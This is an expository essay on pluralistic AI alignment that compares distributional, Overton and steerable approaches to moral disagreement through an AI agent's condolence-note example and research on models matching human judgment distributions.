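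These scores are worse than they look, because the dilemmas were spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, and flipping a coin for every dilemma would also have been off by about 0.25 on average. On the most divided fifth, a coin would have been off by at most 0.1. The GPT models, unlike a coin, could identify the clear cases, but they lost that advantage by answering the rest too consistently.

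The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Russo and colleagues used this difference to improve the match. For each judgment, they drew a few values at random, in proportion to how often people mentioned them on similar topics, and told the model to judge by those values. This cut the average gap from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. Adding random noise couldn't have done this, because it would have worsened the match on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Models given an age and gender instead were no closer to people than the best models without them.

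However, the method needs a large record of people's reasons, and this one comes from Reddit users who chose to comment. The researchers also removed the forum's less common verdicts, including "not enough information". Someone who held view C on the condolence note would have had no way to express it.

### Who gets the kidney?

People can also be undecided, and a model that matches a population should reproduce that indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied choices between two patients who need the same donated kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model was given 14 such pairs, 60 times each.

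People chose the less popular patient 17.31% of the time. The models did so between 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. When they could also choose to flip a coin, people did so regularly and the models rarely did. Rewording the coin-flip option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

In a separate set of cases, which had divided people in earlier research, most models also often disagreed with the majority of people about which patient to favor. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained, for example, and less to time spent waiting. Adding randomness to such a model would bring its shares closer to people's, but the model would still favor the patient most people rejected.

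Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models became better at predicting new decisions by the same people, by up to about 20 percentage points, and started to use the coin flip. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Some of this mismatch may be unavoidable, because the models saw a description of the patients but not of the person deciding. If one person in five flips a coin in every case and the others never do, a model that flips a coin one time in five matches the population perfectly, but it will still sometimes differ from any particular person.

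A common objection to such studies is that one model shouldn't have to behave like a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they compare its answers with people's because a single deployed system often answers the same kind of question repeatedly, not because they treat it as a population. Thousands of consultations with one model may all favor the same kind of patient, when a group of doctors would sometimes have chosen the other. This is a good reason to measure how often the model favors each kind of patient, but it doesn't show that the model should match the doctors' frequencies, since a hospital might reasonably prefer a consistent rule that it can publish and defend.

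### Does reasoning help?

Training models to reason at length before answering has greatly improved their performance in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training also helps models predict how people will disagree. The models had to estimate what share of people would label a post as hate speech, find a particular emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot response to another. "Hate speech" is a value term, so that part of the test is similar to the condolence note case.

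The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. They tested five sizes and 60 combinations of model and prompt. When at least a third of the people disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models won only 18% of the matched comparisons. Making them think longer rarely helped, but asking the ordinary models to reason step by step did, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

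A sample of 40 items suggests why. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the labeling instructions and treated everyone as applying them the same way, while the ordinary model's output considered how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. For the note, the reasoning model would derive the meaning of "deceive" from the rule and predict that nearly everyone would reach the same conclusion. The sample is too small to establish the cause, but training on problems with one right answer could plausibly encourage this approach.

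Ni and colleagues also measured whether models could predict which items people would disagree about. For a two-way choice, the amount of disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. A model that predicts 20% when the true share is 80% gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority wrong. Another model could predict every majority correctly but fail to predict that 40% of people dissent. Researchers therefore need to check both the shares and the amount of disagreement.

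Much smaller models that the researchers trained directly on people's labels often beat the large ones. On pairs of chatbot responses that people disagreed about, the best small model was off by 0.09 and the best large model by 0.18, so training on records of how people disagreed helped more there than size or reasoning.

### Training a model to match

Post-training doesn't have to push models away from the frequencies of human answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with many valid answers, such as opinion surveys, poems and draws from random distributions. Their collection has more than 90 tasks, including separate ones for testing. Each training example describes a task, then lists answers in random order, and the model has to predict each answer in turn.

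For the condolence note, the series might be "not deceptive, deceptive, not deceptive, it depends". The model can't predict which answer comes next, so it does best by giving each one a probability equal to its share of the answers. Ordinary instruction training usually shows one good reply to each request, so it doesn't reward the model for spreading probability across answers in this way.

The researchers tested models from three families on seven datasets kept out of training. Standard instruction-tuned models were further from the target shares than the original text predictors in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum-tuned models were closer than the text predictors in 10 comparisons, about equal in 10 and further away in one. On questions from international opinion surveys, Gemma 3 12B's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target shares was 0.094 as a text predictor, 0.270 after standard instruction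 tuning and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning.

The kind of training data affected the divergence. With the same method and amount of training, the average divergence was 0.086 after training on tasks with many valid answers and 0.111 after training on ordinary tasks with correct answers.

However, Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than standard instruction-tuned models on tests of general ability. The researchers think that being a good assistant and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need separate models for the two jobs. An agent that writes condolence notes could then use a second model to predict how people would judge the notes. The models in the study were also small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

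### Answers without a list of options

Most of these tests ask for one of a few fixed answers, but people also differ in how they explain a verdict or write a note. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured variety in open-ended writing. They represented each text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A human text counted as covered if any model text lay within a set distance of it. For comparison, they measured how well an equally large sample of other people's texts covered the same human texts.

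| Task | Covered by models | Covered by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new uses for everyday objects | 35% | 89% |
| Naming unrelated words | 39% | 89% |
| Writing Harry Potter fan fiction | 47% | 89% |

The shortfall was largest for unusual texts. In the fan fiction, the best-performing model tended to miss passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books and passages in fragmentary prose. Adding other models' output helped less with each model, and the combined output never reached the human level.

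Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased average coverage on the everyday-objects task from 21% to 50%. But the share of model texts that resembled anything people had written fell from 97% to 92%. Coverage is also easier than matching frequencies, because a model gets full credit for a common idea even if it produces it far too often or too rarely. The five models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and much larger models may do better.

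### Tests of recent models

Few tests cover the strongest models of late 2026. A November study of Claude and Gemini models, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), found that prompts that help a model predict individuals' answers can make it less accurate at predicting the share of people who give each answer.

In the condolence note example, a model that knows nothing about the individuals gets the most predictions right by predicting view A for everyone, which is correct for 60 of the 100 people. If it instead draws each prediction at random from the 60/30/10 split, it is right 46% of the time on average (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). The first method has a total variation distance of 0.4 from the population, while the second matches the population apart from chance. A developer who optimizes a model for correct predictions may therefore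 make it worse at distributional pluralism, and a more capable model could be better at finding the most common answer without being better at matching the shares.

### Variation for the wrong reasons

A model can also produce the right share of each answer for reasons that have nothing to do with people's disagreement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short, unrelated descriptions of things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell to moral questions, and tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models on them.

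In dilemmas with no clearly right choice, these additions changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When models judged other people's everyday behavior, the average change in the probability of a verdict was as high as 48 points. Unpleasant descriptions generally made the models more likely to call someone's behavior wrong.

Suppose the agent judges condolence notes to be deceptive 30% of the time, but mostly when the client has mentioned bad weather. Over many notes, its answers could match the 60/30/10 split, but none of the variation would represent the people who hold view B, and clients would be treated differently because of the weather. An agent whose choices depend on how a client phrases the request, as in the tests by Libert and colleagues, would have the same defect.

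Researchers can test whether a model's answers match population frequencies by changing one detail of a request at a time. The share of each answer should stay about the same when someone adds an irrelevant detail, such as a picnic, but should change about as much as people's answers do when the recipient has said that she hates automated messages. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied but fails the second part of this test, because it adds randomness to clear cases as well as disputed ones.

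People can be swayed by irrelevant influences too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics dispute some of this research. The students who sorted borderline objects into categories also changed many of their own answers between sessions. Some of the 60/30/10 split may depend on people's moods when they answered. A model that exactly matches the survey would reproduce the effects of those moods, and there seems to be little reason to want that. Surveying the same people twice would help separate their settled views from passing ones.

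### Harmful views and the missing population

If 70% of a population think it fair to pay women less for the same work, a proportional system would call it fair seven times out of ten. Rare views also cause trouble, because a proportional system that answers a million questions will express a view held by 1% of people about 10,000 times.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest removing unreasonable answers first, but then the system no longer matches the population. If 70% of people hold a view that is removed, the total variation distance between the system's answers and the population's is at least 0.7. The developer has overruled the majority, probably rightly in this case, and has to justify that decision by something other than how many people hold each view.

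It is also unclear whose views a general-purpose system should match. An agent that follows "do not deceive" for clients around the world, for example, has no natural population to choose. This matters less when someone wants to know what a particular group thinks, as when a company tests a survey before sending it to Norwegian nurses.

Matching world opinion by headcount would give India and China more than a third of the weight, even in a conversation between two Norwegians. Matching each country separately would reflect local differences, but models reproduce opinion in some countries much more accurately than in others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models came closest to public opinion in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland and did worst on Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. For many questions, nobody has surveyed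 the local population.

Even perfect surveys of every country would not settle some cases. A client in Norway might have an agent send a condolence note to a friend in Egypt. If most Norwegians hold view A and most Egyptians hold view B, the developer still has to decide which country's distribution of views the agent should match.

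## What should a system do when it must give one verdict alone?

Suppose the developer has settled on a population, and the 100 people surveyed are the right ones to ask. The agent has drafted the condolence note. It can send the note as it is, add a line saying that an AI wrote it, or hold it back. The client is asleep, so nobody is available to read a range of views or choose one. The recipient will see only what the agent does this time, not what it might have done on another run.

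*MoReBench* (2025) tests the moral reasoning of AI models both when they act and when they advise. Its scoring criteria require a definite conclusion more often when the AI has to act, for example as the moderator of an online support group, than when it advises someone else.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes three ways to reach a conclusion when values conflict and share no common scale. The system can weigh them anyway, which assumes a common scale; break the tie arbitrarily; or defer to a person on every decision, which is impractical for large numbers of decisions and impossible when that person is unavailable. Wu and Bodhwani add that representing a disagreement doesn't determine what to do about it. A developer could follow the majority, give every group equal weight, protect whoever would lose most, or draw lots. Each rule can be applied to the same 60/30/10 split of opinion,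 but each rests on a different idea of fairness.

### Drawing a view at random

Under distributional pluralism, a system that has to act picks a view at random. For each note, the agent follows view A with 60% probability, view B with 30% and view C with 10%. Under view A it sends the note as it is, under view B it adds the disclosure, and under view C it tries to work out whether this recipient would mind.

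Two runs on the same note follow different views 54% of the time. The table shows how likely the agent is to follow the recipient's own view, assuming recipients hold the three views in the same proportions as the 100 people.

| Rule | Recipient holds A | Recipient holds B | Recipient holds C | All recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a view by its share | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| Always follow view A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

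So minority views sometimes prevail, but the lottery doesn't direct disclosures to the people who want them. The agent is as likely to draw view B for a recipient who holds it as for one who thinks the disclosure is pointless.

A client who dislikes the disclosure can also defeat a lottery by deleting the note and running the request again. Over three tries, the agent has a 94% chance of following view A at least once. The developer could prevent this by making one draw that governs every note. All recipients would then get the same treatment, but the policy would still depend on chance. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that drawing one person to settle all questions gives everybody the same welfare on average as drawing a new person for each question.

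### The case for lotteries

Economists call this rule random dictatorship, because one randomly chosen person decides the outcome. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a system which matches population shares exactly is a random dictatorship, and they see several advantages in it. Each group's influence is proportional to its size, no group can gain more than its share by misreporting its views, and small shifts in opinion cause only small changes in behavior. By contrast, common ways of training on people's preferences turn a 51/49 split into the same answer every time, and that answer flips if two people in 100 change their minds.

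A developer can prevent sudden flips without a lottery, for example by changing a published rule only after opinion has shifted by a wide margin. Misreporting is harder to prevent. Suppose 45 people want the plain note, 35 want the agent to hold it back but would accept a disclosure as their second choice, and 20 want the disclosure. If the option with the most first-place votes wins, the agent sends the plain note. But if the 35 pretend that disclosure is their first choice, disclosure wins with 55 votes.

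*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes a rule that gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences. The rule draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the result, so an honest ballot is always best. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, only rules of this kind both prevent manipulation and never select an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. These rules can differ only in how likely each voter's ballot is to be drawn.

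The theorem supports lotteries less than it may seem to. Gibbard intended it as bad news and called the rules that resist manipulation "grossly defective" for making community decisions. When there are only two options, a majority vote also resists manipulation, so the theorem doesn't single out lotteries. Wojtowicz and colleagues get a similar result for AI systems that face a series of two-way choices, under a common simplifying assumption about people's preferences. So a lottery has no special advantage if the agent can only send the note or hold it back.

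Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel. If 99 people slightly prefer one outcome and the other person would suffer terribly from it, the lottery still picks that outcome 99 times in 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can be arbitrarily worse than the best available policy. The problem was much milder in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, where minorities with strong preferences rarely faced indifferent majorities. It could easily be worse for the condolence note, since people who see no deception may barely care about a disclosure, while a grieving recipient may care a great deal.

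Developers who want to sample by share need to know what share of people put each answer first. They usually ask people to compare two answers at a time, and Kim and colleagues prove that such comparisons can't always reveal the shares. Suppose half of the people rank the plain note first, the disclosed note second and holding back third, while the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison is a tie, and nobody puts the disclosed note first. Now suppose half rank the disclosed note first, the plain note second and holding back third, while the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison is still a tie, but half of the people put the disclosed note first. To distinguish these cases, the developer would have to ask people directly for their first choices.

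Some developers may already be using a lottery or majority rule without having chosen it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model that learns to give each answer as often as people do has the same average effect on welfare as asking a random labeler each time, which is a lottery. If training instead makes the model always give the majority's answer, even when people split 51/49, the developer is using majority rule.

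### Treating like cases alike

The main objection to sampling is that it treats identical cases differently. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called laws that do this "checkerboard" statutes in his 1986 book *Law's Empire*. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) summarizes the main example, in which a community evenly divided over abortion prohibits it only for women born in odd-numbered years. The law reflects the division of opinion accurately, and each side can say it produces fewer injustices than complete defeat would.

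Most people would still reject such a law. Dworkin attributed this to integrity, a separate political virtue that requires a state to act on one coherent set of principles. The checkerboard state justifies half of its conduct with a principle it must reject to justify the other half. An agent that samples has the same problem when it tells one mourner that an AI wrote her note but doesn't tell the next.

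Westmoreland thinks we don't need integrity to object to checkerboard laws, because they are already unjust. In his view, Dworkin could call them just only by assuming that justice means minimizing the number of injustices, which would sometimes require a state to convict an innocent person. So someone can reject Dworkin's theory and still object to sampling, because a recipient who asks why she got no disclosure deserves a better reason than the result of a draw.

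A random draw gives every recipient the same chance, which is a good defense of lotteries when not everyone can have a benefit or escape a burden. Governments have used lotteries to draft soldiers for this reason, and researchers use them to assign patients in drug trials. But the agent could add a disclosure to every note, so this defense doesn't apply to disclosures.

Proportional division works well for things that can be split, such as money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* discusses donors who divide their money among charities according to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each one. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A developer could likewise divide 1,000 condolence notes 600/300/100 among three approaches, but each recipient would still get one note and no share of the others.

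Even where a lottery is defensible, many people dislike it. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, told students about two accident victims who both needed the only available intensive care unit. One was a 69-year-old woman, and the other a 32-year-old man who had caused the crash. In one group, 59% judged the arguments for saving each equally strong. In another group, only 17% said the doctors should toss a coin. When the question was about fairness, 36% chose the coin.

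Keren and Teigen also describe a New York judge who flipped a coin to decide between 20 and 30 days in jail. The judge's critics accepted that either sentence might be right but objected to the method. According to Keren and Teigen, people may reject coin flips because a coin can't give reasons or take responsibility. A language model that samples its verdicts adds a further problem, because it can write a persuasive justification for whichever verdict it draws.

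One compromise, recommended in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), is to always pick the option that beats every other in a two-way vote, and to randomize only when no such option exists. That happens, for example, when the plain note beats the disclosed note, the disclosed note beats holding back, and holding back beats the plain note. This rule avoids most of the inconsistency, but it also removes most of the protection for minorities. If 60 of the 100 people prefer the plain note to both alternatives, the agent always sends it. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that using this rule to compare AI models can favor models that serve some groups of users very badly.

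### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a way to keep some benefits of a lottery without holding one. It suggests that someone unsure which moral view is right should imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins.

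The imaginary lottery gives large parties a reason to negotiate. Under majority rule, a party with 51% of the delegates can ignore everyone else. If a lottery will decide, every vote for another option lowers that party's chance of winning, so it may offer concessions to win those votes.

Newberry and Ord's example is Kira, who is choosing dinner and divides her confidence among four moral views.

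| Dinner | Only human welfare matters (40%) | Vertebrate welfare matters (30%) | All animal welfare matters (10%) | Eating pork is forbidden (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the meal most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would choose the curry, which has only a 30% chance. The two views that reject the curry do so only because Kira would enjoy another meal a little more, while the pork pie and the linguine each face a serious objection.

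The condolence note with a disclosure resembles the curry. Delegates for view A might prefer the note without the disclosure but lose little from one extra line. Delegates for view B care less about who writes business emails, so they could get that line by promising to support view A on those emails.

A deal is possible only if both sides prefer it to the lottery. Suppose two equal parties each rate their own favorite at 10 and the other side's at 1. The lottery is then worth 5.5 to each. They would accept a compromise that both rate at 7, but unless they dislike taking risks, they would reject one that both rate at 5.

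Trading votes also requires the parliament to consider several decisions together. An agent that handles one message at a time can't exchange a concession on condolences for one on business emails. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate decisions can together produce a result that is worse, according to every view, than an available alternative, but that considering everything at once is too complex to be very practical. Using one rule for a whole class of messages would be a reasonable middle course.

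The bargaining is imaginary, so whoever imagines it decides how much each party cares. If a model simulates the delegates, it could exaggerate view A's objection to a disclosure and conclude that no deal is possible, with nobody present to notice the mistake.

### Weighing the cost of being wrong

The agent could also weigh the harm it would do if each view were right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a general version of this approach, called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. For each act, the decision-maker multiplies how good the act is according to each view by the probability that the view is true, then adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total.

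Suppose the agent can only send the plain note or hold it back, and divide the ten people who hold view C evenly between the other two views. Now 35% call the note deceptive and 65% don't. Let sending the note cost 5 if it is deceptive, and let withholding it cost 1 if it isn't. Then

Expected cost of sending = 0.35 × 5 = 1.75

Expected cost of withholding = 0.65 × 1 = 0.65

The agent should withhold the note, although most people would send it. Given how bad each error is assumed to be, withholding is better whenever the probability of deception is above 1/6, or about 17%. The share of people who see deception stays between 30% and 40% however the agent divides those who hold view C, so the division doesn't change the verdict.

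However, this calculation uses 35% as the probability that the note is deceptive, and the survey measured only how many people think it is. Those are different quantities even under ideal conditions. Suppose there is a correct answer, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each person independently has the same probability r of being right. Because the 65 people outnumber the other 35 by 30, the odds that the note is not deceptive are

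(r / (1 − r))³⁰

| Chance that each person is right | Probability that the note is deceptive | Expected cost of sending | Expected cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Below 0.001% | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
| 51% | 23% | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| 49% | 77% | 3.84 | 0.23 |

The same survey result can mean that deception is nearly impossible, fairly unlikely or quite likely, depending on how reliable people are, and which act is better can change too. Real people also don't judge independently. If most of the 65 misunderstand how agents write notes, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

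The problem is worse if the dispute has no correct answer, as Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts allows, because then the survey can't estimate the probability that a verdict is right. The numbers make more sense as a prediction about the recipient. If she resembles the 100 people, there is roughly a 35% chance that she would consider the note deceptive if she knew how the agent had written it. A survey of people like her would give a better estimate. In the earlier example where recipients split 40/50/10, dividing view C's 10% evenly between the other two views raises that chance to 55%, so the expected loss would be 2.75 from sending and 0.45 from withholding.

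People also disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Withholding is better only if a deceptive note is at least 1.86 times (65/35) as bad as an unnecessary silence. Some people who see no deception may also think a little deception in a kind letter would do hardly any harm.

Views that assign enormous stakes can also dominate the calculation. Suppose one person in 100 believes that any condolence written by a machine desecrates the dead, a harm of 500. That belief adds 0.01 × 500 = 5 to the total harm of sending the message, nearly three times as much as all the other objections combined. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism, and point out that there is no accepted way to compare how much is at stake under different moral views.

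One response is to put all views on the same scale, scoring each view's worst act 0 and its best act 1. If the agent can only send or withhold, sending then scores 0.65 and withholding 0.35, the shares of people who favor each. This is majority rule again, so the earlier result came from the unequal losses.

Finding a better third act can matter more than refining the probabilities. Suppose people who see no deception rate the plain note at 1, the disclosed note at 0.8 and holding back at 0, while the others rate them at 0, 1 and 0.6. The disclosed note then averages 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the plain note and 0.21 for holding back.

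### Acts that every view permits

Overton pluralism gives no verdict, but the agent can use the window to rule acts out. It looks for an act that every view in the window would allow, without deciding which view is right. The table covers only the rule "do not deceive".

| Act | View A | View B | View C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the note as it is | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if the recipient wouldn't mind |
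| Send it with a disclosure | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hold it back | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Two acts pass, and the disclosed note is probably the better choice because it also gives the recipient some comfort. The agent doesn't need to know how many people hold each view, compare the stakes or decide what "deceptive" means.

This method only works if there is an act that every view accepts. The client may have forbidden any mention of AI, or the charter may also include the rule "do not distress the bereaved", and some people will find a disclosure cold. When two patients need the same kidney, there may be no such act, and leaving the kidney unused would be worse than giving it to either patient.

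Requiring every view's permission also gives each view a veto, so the threshold for including a view in the window determines who can block the agent. If the window includes the view that machines should never write condolences, the agent can't send the note, even if only one person in 100 holds that view. Widening the window adds vetoes. Suppose each view independently has an 80% chance of allowing a given act. The chance that all of them allow it is 51% with three views, 11% with ten and 1.4% with nineteen, the number of groups that OvertonBench found on firing government workers.

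A weaker veto would stop only serious harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that maximize average welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum level. They applied these rules to the estimated preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot responses. Raising the minimum protected the people who would otherwise have lost most but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for that drop. For the condolence note, such a minimum could protect a recipient who would feel betrayed without letting someone who merely finds AI letters tasteless block them. The developer would still have to judge how badly each person would be hurt.

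Vetoes also favor inaction, because prohibitions such as "do not deceive" mostly restrict what an agent does. An agent can obey this one by never sending anything. But a mourner who hears nothing from a close friend may be hurt, and the client may be blamed for it. Waiting a few hours for the client to wake up does little harm unless the funeral is that morning.

In other cases, inaction is one of the disputed choices. An agent that manages an elderly client's bank account may see a large transfer to a stranger. Some people would call it harmful to let the money go, and others would call it harmful to override the client's decision. If the agent does nothing, the transfer goes through. A system should therefore apply the same test to inaction as to any other act, rather than defaulting to inaction whenever views conflict.

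### A perspective fixed beforehand

The developer or another authorized body can avoid most of these calculations by using the steerable target and choosing a perspective before the agent encounters the case. An agent instructed to treat undisclosed AI authorship as deceptive will disclose its authorship in every note, if it follows the instruction reliably.

A fixed perspective fits the idea of integrity much better than a lottery. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, quotes Dworkin's demand that a state follow "a single, coherent set of principles even when its citizens are divided". A fixed perspective also makes mistakes easier to find. If an agent that samples sends a note without a disclosure, a reader can't tell from that note alone whether the agent followed its policy, because the policy permits notes with or without one. Under a fixed rule that requires disclosure,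 leaving it out is clearly an error. If the rule seems wrong, the recipient can complain to whoever wrote it.

The drawback is that people who disagree with the rule always lose. A rule that follows view B agrees with only 30% of the people, compared with 46% for sampling. But these percentages measure only agreement, and an unwanted line of disclosure probably burdens people less than an unwanted deception. The developer should therefore consider how much each group would lose as well as its size.

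Consistency can also preserve a bad decision. Waldron observes that Dworkin's later work doesn't explain why treating people as equals requires a community to stand by past decisions it now considers mistaken, when it could apply better principles just as consistently. A developer that changes its mind about disclosure can announce a new rule and apply it to everyone from a given date. Recipients before and after that date would be treated differently, but unlike the victims of a checkerboard law, they could learn why.

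A fixed perspective still does not settle every case. The principle "Undisclosed AI authorship is deceptive" covers a note that the agent wrote alone. It applies less clearly if the client dictated three sentences and the agent added a fourth, or if the agent only corrected the grammar. More principles would settle some of these cases but could conflict with each other. Because the client is asleep, the agent would have to decide on its own whether adding a fourth sentence makes it an author.

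## Do the targets hold up on cases nobody has judged?

Suppose the agent sends the condolence note and the widow writes back with two pages of memories and a question for the client about her husband. The client is still away, so the agent could keep answering in the client's name, perhaps for weeks. The 100 people surveyed judged only a single note, and nobody knows how they would divide over a whole correspondence.

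A distributional system has no shares to match here. It could reuse 60/30/10, but that assumes people would see no important difference between one note and weeks of letters.

When nobody has judged a case, an Overton system has no debate to collect views from. A view can qualify for the window on its evidence alone, so the system could work out a list of views by itself, but it might miss an objection that arises only in the new case. For example, someone might accept the note but reject the correspondence because the recipient is now confiding in a friend who never reads her letters.

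A steerable system does better on new cases if its instruction is broad enough to cover them. "Treat undisclosed AI authorship as deceptive" covers the letters as well as the note. But an instruction to act as a secretary would gives little guidance, since few secretaries have carried on a friendship for an employer. The model then has to extend the secretary's perspective to the new case, and another model might extend it differently.

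### Can simulated people fill the gap?

If nobody has surveyed people about the correspondence, a model can predict what they would say. The disagreement score 4x̄(1 − x̄) comes from a framework for such predictions called DELTA. For the condolence note, the score was 0.91. Dong and colleagues designed DELTA to compare rules, so they average the score over m cases:

DELTA = (1/m) Σ 4 x̄ⱼ (1 − x̄ⱼ)

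Here x̄ⱼ is the raters' average judgment on case j. The framework works with human raters, but Dong and colleagues also built a version in which models do everything. GPT-5 writes cases that comply with one rule and violate another, which tends to expose small differences in the rules' wording. It also invents raters in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a paragraph about each rater's values and concerns, then judges the cases as that person. Without these paragraphs, the raters' answers were too similar.

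Suppose 30 simulated raters judge the correspondence under "do not deceive". Six say the rule permits it, 18 say the rule prohibits it, and six say neither. The average is 0.3 and the disagreement is 0.84, of which 0.64 is between raters and 0.20 is within raters. The within-rater part is twice the note's 0.10, so more information about the case might help some raters decide.

Dong and colleagues compared the simulation with real people on 20 rules about campus speech, which ranged from a promise of a "welcoming environment" to a strict legal test for incitement. For each rule, 30 American adults, balanced by political party, judged 20 real controversies. The simulation's ranking of the rules by ambiguity correlated with the human ranking at 0.48. Asking a model directly about each rule's ambiguity worked much worse, even when the prompt told it to imagine people disagreeing about particular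 cases.

A correlation of 0.48 is moderate, and it applies to whole rules. An agent handling the correspondence has to predict one case, which is harder because errors on single cases can cancel out when they are averaged over a rule. The score also doesn't show which side is larger, so a high score is better used to warn that people would probably disagree than to give a distributional system the share of people on each side.

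Even as a warning, 0.84 means little by itself because, as Dong and colleagues stress, scores are comparable only when the same raters judge the same cases. The rankings stabilize with about 30 simulated raters and 50 to 60 cases, but that shows only that different samples from one invented pool give similar rankings. The generated cases may also miss situations that nobody writing a rule would have anticipated. Dong and colleagues warn that simulated raters could give policymaking a "veneer of stakeholder consultation" when nobody has consulted the stakeholders.

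### Why is agreement on old cases weak evidence?

A model that reaches the same verdicts as people for different reasons may decide an unusual case differently, as can happen with organizations' policies. A developer who trusts a model on new cases because it has matched people on thousands of old ones may therefore be mistaken.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of failure in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's across 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, or a single letter, in 30 of those scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. The table gives average ratings before and after four of the changes, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

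| Scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard | To "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing an elevator door on someone elderly | A neighbor → a mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts first | Before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copying from a classmate | Exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

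In the first three rows, people's ratings changed, but the model's barely did. In the last row, the model's ratings changed with people's, so it was at least somewhat sensitive to meaning. People's ratings also became more spread out after all four changes, so shares from the original scenario would have been a poor guide to the new one.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model and is old by late 2026, and the strongest current models would probably account for the mosquito. The experiment still shows that a model can reach a correlation of 0.95 on familiar cases and make large errors on cases that look almost the same.

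### The same verdict for different reasons

Comparing reasons can reveal differences that don't show up in verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 short moral cases, each judged by three people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

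Some of the cases pair a duty with an excuse. In one, a driver is asked whether he should pay cash at the toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

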